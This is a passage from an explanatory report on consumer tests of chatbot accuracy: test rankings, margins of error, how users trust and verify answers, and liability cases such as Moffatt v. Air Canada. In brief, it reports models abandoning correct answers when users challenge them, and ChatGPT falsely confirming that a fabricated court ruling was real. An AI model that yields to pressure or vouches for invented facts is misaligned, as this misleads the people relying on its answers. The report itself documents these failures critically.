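With web search on, a chatbot's app and its developer interface can draw on very different pages. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put each shopping question to the app and then, a fraction of a second later, to the developer interface. The average overlap between the websites cited was 12% for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. If each answer cited ten websites and they had two in common, the overlap would be two out of 18, or 11%. The Decoder reports a similar finding from a German study of more than 24,000 answers about the news. By default,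 ChatGPT relied more on encyclopedias and niche sites through the developer interface than in the app. Neither comparison measured accuracy, so they don't establish whether different sources lead to different error rates.

The companies are therefore right that a consumer might have seen a different answer, especially one with different links. But apart from Google's late retest of Full Fact's questions, they have offered little evidence that it would have been better. The errors the EBU found were in the consumer versions, and a gap of a few points can't explain a failure rate like Saturn's 57%.

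Another difference, which companies mention less often, is conversation history. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, points out that people normally have longer conversations, with chatbots that remember earlier ones. Most consumer tests leave this out even when they use the app, because careful testers start a new chat for every question.

### Web search and paid versions

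Turning web search on or off can change the error rate more than the choice of channel does, and Which? notes that search options are often off by default. Search usually lowers the error rate on a factual quiz but can raise it in a test like NewsGuard's.

Paid models usually fail less often than free ones, though the improvement varies by product. In Saturn's test, free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. That 14-point gap is smaller than the 26-point range among free models, from 56% for ChatGPT-5.6 Luna to 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The best model overall, the paid Claude Opus 5, failed 39% of the time, and 67% on hard questions.

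Product.ai's results show the same unevenness. The rate of costly errors fell from 44% in the free version of Claude to 21% in the paid version, but only from 56% to 54% for Gemini. Free products can also do very well, as GPT-5.5 did on voting rules. Users might therefore avoid as many errors by switching to a different free chatbot as by paying for their current one.

### How much could be chance?

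Testers who picked another 40 questions would get a somewhat different score. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the usual estimate of the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For a chatbot that gets 70% of 40 questions right, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/40), or about 14 percentage points either way. If testers drew many random sets of 40 similar questions, about 95% of the scores would fall within that margin of the true rate.

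The estimate is only a rough guide to Which?'s scores, because its experts gave marks, which usually vary less than pass-or-fail results. If most answers earned between 50 and 90 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, the margin for 40 questions would be about 6 points. All the tools answered largely the same questions, so an unusually hard set would have lowered every tool's score. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the scores. Which? didn't choose its questions at random, though, and the formula can't correct for an unrepresentative set.

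The next table applies these estimates to gaps between two products' scores. The margin for a gap is larger than for a single score because chance affects both scores. The Which? rows assume a standard deviation of 20 marks.

| Comparison | Questions or prompts per product | Gap | Rough margin for the gap | Does the gap survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which? 2025: Perplexity over Meta AI | 40 | 16 points | 9 points | Yes |
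| Which? 2025: Perplexity over ChatGPT | 40 | 7 points | 9 points | No |
| Which? 2026: Gemini over ChatGPT | 15 | 8 points | 14 points | No |
| ISD: GPT-5.5 over Grok | 150 | 23 points | 9 points | Yes |
| ISD: GPT-5.5 over Gemini | 150 | 5 points | 8 points | No |
| NewsGuard 2025: Claude over Pi | 30 | 47 points | 21 points | Yes |
| Saturn: Claude Opus 5 over Claude Haiku 4.5 | 121 | 43 points | 11 points | Yes |

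These tests can generally identify a product that does much better or worse than the others, but they can't reliably rank the rest. Meta AI's last place in the 2025 Which? test is probably real, but second place could easily have gone to any of three other tools. NewsGuard's 30 prompts covered only ten claims, which makes its sample smaller than it looks, but the gap between Claude and Pi is large enough to be meaningful anyway.

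Saturn's total of more than 10,000 answers has the same weakness. Asking a question five times shows how much a model's answers vary, but not how the model would do on a new question. The margin in the table is therefore based on 121 questions, not 605 answers.

### Repeated questions and disagreeing graders

A chatbot's answers to the same question can vary a good deal. In the experiment described by SciTechDaily, ChatGPT gave consistent answers to ten identical prompts in only about 73% of cases. Product.ai found that the free version of Gemini contradicted itself 29% of the time. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each shopping question three times, the chatbots and AI Overviews changed whether they called any product "the best" for 27% to 40% of the questions.

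Over hundreds of questions, lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out, so a single run can still give a fair average. It is much less reliable for checking an individual error. If a chatbot gives a wrong tax rate one time in five, a tester who asks once will probably miss the error. If a tester does catch it and the company repeats the question once, the company will probably get the right answer, so the two can disagree even though both accurately report what they saw.

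Error rates also depend on who does the grading. Graders have little to disagree about when they only have to compare an answer with a key. Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 items by hand and agreed with their automated grading on 98.7% of them. Judging whether an omission could mislead someone is harder, which probably explains some of the wide spread between broadcasters in the EBU study.

Grading mistakes matter most when the true error rate is low. Suppose a grader misjudges 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. If half of a chatbot's answers are wrong, these mistakes cancel out and the measured rate is still 50%. If only 5% are wrong, the measured rate is 9.5%, nearly twice the true rate. As chatbots improve, testers will need more accurate graders to measure their error rates.

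### Why ChatGPT's rank keeps changing

ChatGPT has come first in some tests and close to last in others.

| Test | What the ranking measures | ChatGPT's place | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, mid-2025 | Fewest answers with a significant issue | 2nd of 4 | Perplexity |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Fewest false claims repeated | Joint 7th of 10 | Claude |
| Which?, September 2025 | Overall score | 5th of 6 | Perplexity |
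| NewsBench, May 2026 | Fewest answers with a factual error | 1st of 4 | ChatGPT |
| ISD, June 2026 | Most accurate and complete answers in English | 1st of 6 | ChatGPT |
| Which?, mid-2026 | Overall score on money questions | Joint 4th of 5 | Gemini |

ChatGPT's rise to first place in 2026 may be partly due to newer models, since the EBU had tested GPT-4o and the ISD tested GPT-5.5. That can't explain why ChatGPT then tied for last on money questions, but that ranking depended on more than accuracy, and the gap between first and last place was within the margin of error.

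Two shopping tests from the autumn of 2026 ranked Gemini and Perplexity in opposite order. Product.ai found that costly errors were most common in Gemini's answers and least common in those from the paid version of Perplexity. The company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands and counted links to risky sites, such as shops that impersonate real retailers. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Both rankings can be right, because a chatbot can get a laptop's price right and still send the buyer to a fake shop.

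A shopper who picked a chatbot from either ranking would avoid one risk but might still face the other. A ranking is therefore most useful to someone whose questions resemble those in the test, and only for the chatbot version tested.

### Where the tests agree

The test results are more consistent on the kinds of errors than on their frequency. In both the ISD and Saturn tests, chatbots left out information much more often than they invented it, and many answers in DECO's test in Portugal also omitted exceptions.

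Chatbots also tend to do better on stable facts that many websites explain than on rules that have recently changed, apply in only one place or depend on several conditions. Which? saw this with savings rates, the ISD with Arizona's signature deadline and Saturn with interacting tax rules. Even GPT-5.5, which led the ISD's ranking, got the Arizona deadline wrong.

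## How people use the answers, and which precautions help

An error in a chatbot's answer does harm mainly when someone believes it. Most people who ask chatbots factual questions say they trust the answers, and few open the links that would let them check.

### How much people trust chatbots

The polling company Yonder surveyed 4,189 UK adults for Which? in September 2025. According to Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, 51% used AI to search the web. Of those, 47% trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did 65% of frequent users. A third of all respondents believed AI draws on authoritative sources. About one in five always or often relied on it for medical advice, and one in eight for legal advice.

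*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports trust figures from the Reuters Institute's nine-country survey, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). Of the people who asked AI factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, and the figure for people seeking advice was 76%. Asked why they use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said it was more reliable than other sources.

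Trust is higher among users partly because people who distrust chatbots avoid them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a US survey from February 2026, 45% of adults who don't use chatbots gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason. So the 65% figure for frequent users in the Which? survey doesn't show that using chatbots makes people more trusting.

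*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults conducted in June 2026. The survey found that 34% used chatbots for health, and 15% did so to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of those who used chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and 48% found it somewhat helpful. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because a wrong answer can seem helpful until it causes a problem.

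Most answers in several of the tests were right, so high trust isn't necessarily a mistake. But people trust the wrong answers as much as the right ones, which is dangerous.

### How often people check

For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used a chatbot at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and only 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. Comparing several chatbots was among the least common methods.

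Browsing records suggest that people check sources much less often than they say they do. In the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025), a third said they consistently clicked through from AI search answers to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. But *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which used records of people's browsing, found that only 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in it. People clicked on ordinary results in 8% of these visits, about half as often as on pages without an Overview. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether, doing so on 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without one.

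The survey and the browsing records count different things, since someone who usually checks important answers may still make many searches that aren't worth checking. People also tend to overstate good habits. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that ChatGPT users checked references the most, clicking on them about 12% of the time and hovering over them about 22% of the time. Users were highly satisfied even with a chatbot whose references were less accurate.

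Somewhere around four in ten people who use chatbots for news always or often click through to news sources, based on figures in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The published figure is 4%, compared with 19% for search engines, but it understates how often chatbot users click through because it is a share of all people in the 27 countries surveyed, and only 9% of them used chatbots for news. Chatbot users were also more likely than search users to say they clicked to verify the news.

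Some people question the chatbot instead. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed almost half a million exchanges from two collections of real conversations. In 28.7% of replies to answers that could be checked, users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. These replies were concentrated in certain conversations, and in a tenth of the longer ones, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of such answers. The records can't show whether the other users checked elsewhere.

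Biswas and Lin also found that 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.3% contained a written-out web address. The real gap is probably smaller because the saved records lost some links. Perplexity normally shows its sources, but only 0.5% of its recorded answers contained an address.

### Can people spot a wrong answer?

In an experiment on looking up information, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave participants a mixture of right and wrong chatbot answers. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Those who considered themselves more familiar with chatbots also did worse when it was wrong. According to the International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people follow bad automated advice because they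 overlook signs of an error or consider the system's judgement better than their own.

Presentation can make this worse. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research in which a coherent, confident tone led people to overestimate reliability, and people trusted answers with references even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, described in *PaperTrail* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

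Citing a well-known name can add to the effect. In a British survey of 1,000 people for a publishers' association, more than 90% trusted an AI answer if they completely trusted the source it cited, compared with about 25% if they felt neutral about the source (Reeves, 2026, *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*). The association has an interest in showing that its members' names are valuable, but the result is plausible. If it holds, errors credited to a trusted name, such as Gemini's false reliability score for the Lexus GX, would be especially persuasive.

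### Do warnings and confidence labels help?

The standard warning that a chatbot can make mistakes seems to have limited effect. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated short passages of advice shown with different disclaimers. Across 378 ratings, trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 and stayed high whichever disclaimer they saw. *PaperTrail* mentions another experiment in which a simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced overreliance, so the wording and position may matter.

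Another idea is to show how confident the model is. Warren and colleagues tested this on 5,151 Americans, each of whom saw one chatbot answer about gardening, maths or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, sources combined with cautious or confident wording, or no indicator. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the answer was. The effect disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, but ordinary users are seldom told, so their first impression matters more. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever the indicator.

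The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether a low-confidence label would make someone look up the answer. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was right. The interviews also revealed a problem with high-confidence labels, as one user assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

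More detailed signals of uncertainty can backfire, so designers can't assume they will lead to better decisions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing a model's uncertainty. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the chatbot more, perhaps because the unmarked words looked confirmed. Showing uncertainty about the relations between parts of an answer made people do fewer web searches and open fewer links. By contrast, Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

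### What the evidence says about common advice

**Turning on web search** is sensible for anything that may have changed since the model's training, such as a savings rate. In the ISD's voting test, only a third of the answers without links were accurate and complete. The main drawback is that a search can find an outdated or planted page, as it did in NewsGuard's tests. The consumer tests did not ask the same questions with search on and off, so they can't show how many errors it prevents.

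**Stating your country helps, and stating the date may too.** Which? found that chatbots tended to give American information, including on investments and travel insurance, unless the question made clear that the user was in the UK. For UK users, naming the nation is worthwhile too. The answer can still be out of date. The ISD's questions named the state, but five of the six models gave Arizona's old signature deadline. None of these tests measured whether adding a date helps, but asking about "the 2025/26 tax year" at least makes it easier to notice an answer about another year.

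**Asking for primary sources** may help, though the wording of the request may matter. Barry of Consumer Reports got better car advice when he did this, but he published no figures. *Sources of Truth* (2026) added "List your Sources" to questions about mental health, which raised the average number of citations only from 16.6 to 19.9, with nearly all of the increase coming from ChatGPT. The share of citations from government and other public bodies rose by two percentage points. A longer list of links is worth little in itself, since *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* found that how often a chatbot cites sources does not predict its accuracy. It is reasonable to name the source you want, such as HMRC or the manufacturer.

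**Opening the source** is the precaution with the best support. Warren and colleagues report that in Kim's experiment, people who checked the sources were better at judging when they could rely on the chatbot, although some still accepted wrong answers. Barry discovered that the Lexus score was false when he opened the link. An official page may also contain an exception that the chatbot left out, which checking each sentence of the answer would not reveal. But a source that matches the answer can still be wrong or out of date, so the user has to consider who published it and when.

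The main obstacle to checking sources is the effort it takes. Agnoli and colleagues found that health-related AI Overviews that cited any sources cited an average of 8.5. Few people will read them all, but readers can look in them for the one claim they intend to act on.

**Asking the model to look at the evidence again is a better check than only asking "Are you sure?"** When Schwartz asked whether the fabricated Varghese ruling was real, ChatGPT told him it was. Models can also abandon correct answers when challenged. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban and colleagues (2023) challenged models' answers to classification questions. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. Those models are old, and newer ones may hold on to correct answers better.

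Rechecking an answer is more useful with new evidence. Models did much better at judging political claims when Stanford researchers gave them relevant fact checks. A user can paste in the official page, or ask for the exact sentence that supports the answer and then find it on the page. Asking the original question again in a new chat may also help. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models made fewer errors when they abstained after giving two different answers.

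**Asking a second chatbot** can provide a useful warning if the answers disagree, but agreement proves little. Suppose two chatbots each get 10% of a certain kind of question wrong. Both would be wrong only 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but they could both be wrong up to 10% of the time if they relied on the same outdated page. In the Which? tests, ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistaken ISA allowance, and Copilot and AI Overviews both quoted old capital gains tax rates.

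**Consulting a professional** in person allows a doctor to examine the patient and an adviser to ask for missing facts, which many people in the Oxford trial of symptom advice failed to give the chatbot. In one study of questions about weight-loss surgery, human experts gave more incorrect answers than chatbots, but that study graded written answers, not in-person consultations. The consumer tests did not follow people to see whether a professional saved them from a bad answer. Consulting a professional about every question would also be too expensive, and it is unnecessary for a tax rate that the government publishes.

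### A refund and a tax rate

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be and how easily the user can find the right answer. The table gives four examples of questions from a user in England, two of them about Brightwell, the invented kettle shop.

| Question | Cost of a wrong answer | Ease of checking | Reasonable precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to return my £40 kettle to Brightwell? | At most £40 | Easy, on the shop's returns page | Open the page |
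| Will Brightwell mind if the box is slightly torn? | Perhaps an argument with the shop | Harder, if the rules don't mention it | Accept the answer, or ask the shop |
| What rate of capital gains tax do I pay on shares I sold in June 2025? | £800 in this example | Easy, on gov.uk | Always open the page |
| How much tax relief can I claim on a home that I lived in and later rented out? | Possibly thousands of pounds | Hard, because it depends on the property's history | Ask a tax adviser |

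Suppose the user pays higher-rate tax and made a capital gain of £20,000 above the tax-free allowance. A chatbot that uses the rate from before October 2024 would calculate the tax at 20%, or £4,000. The correct rate for June 2025 was 24%, or £4,800. If the chance of such an error were 5%, checking would save £40 on average, which is worth a minute's work. The government's page is a better check than a second chatbot because it lists the rates for each period, while the chatbot might repeat the old rate.

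At the same 5%, checking the kettle answer would save only £2 on average. But it's just as quick, and the page also mentions the required return number.

The relief question is different because the user may find the official page and still misread the rules or not realise that a certain date matters. A chatbot can still explain the terms and help prepare questions for the adviser, since an error at that stage is likely to be noticed before the user files a tax return.

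### Who pays for a wrong answer

When a chatbot's mistake costs money, the user usually pays. A shopper who misses Brightwell's deadline because of ChatGPT can't expect the shop to make an exception, and the taxpayer still owes HMRC the £800. Companies that make general chatbots tell users to check the answers, and their terms usually limit the companies' liability.

A business that puts a chatbot on its own website has less protection. In November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

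In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer a false answer. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, and that Moffatt could have found the right rule through a link in the answer. The tribunal ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of it less than another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning also depends on the relationship between a company and its customer, so it would be of little help to someone who got the same false answer from ChatGPT.

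Wrong answers can also harm people who never used the chatbot. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in May 2025. The Georgia court found that the journalist had not believed the claim, that ChatGPT's warnings would have made a reasonable reader cautious, and that Walters had suffered no loss. Such warnings may therefore protect a company in court even when they do little to reduce users' trust.

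Other claimants may have stronger cases. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements that he had taken part in the Capitol riot, and the two sides settled in August 2025. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview that wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says it lost customers as a result, which would give it the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. As of late 2025, that case was still pending, and no American court had awarded damages for a chatbot's defamatory statements.

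The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, commissioned the Mills Review of AI in retail finance. Which? reports that the review discussed whether consumers could get compensation from AI companies for inaccurate financial advice, which they can't yet do. Customers of an authorised financial adviser can already complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to compensate them.
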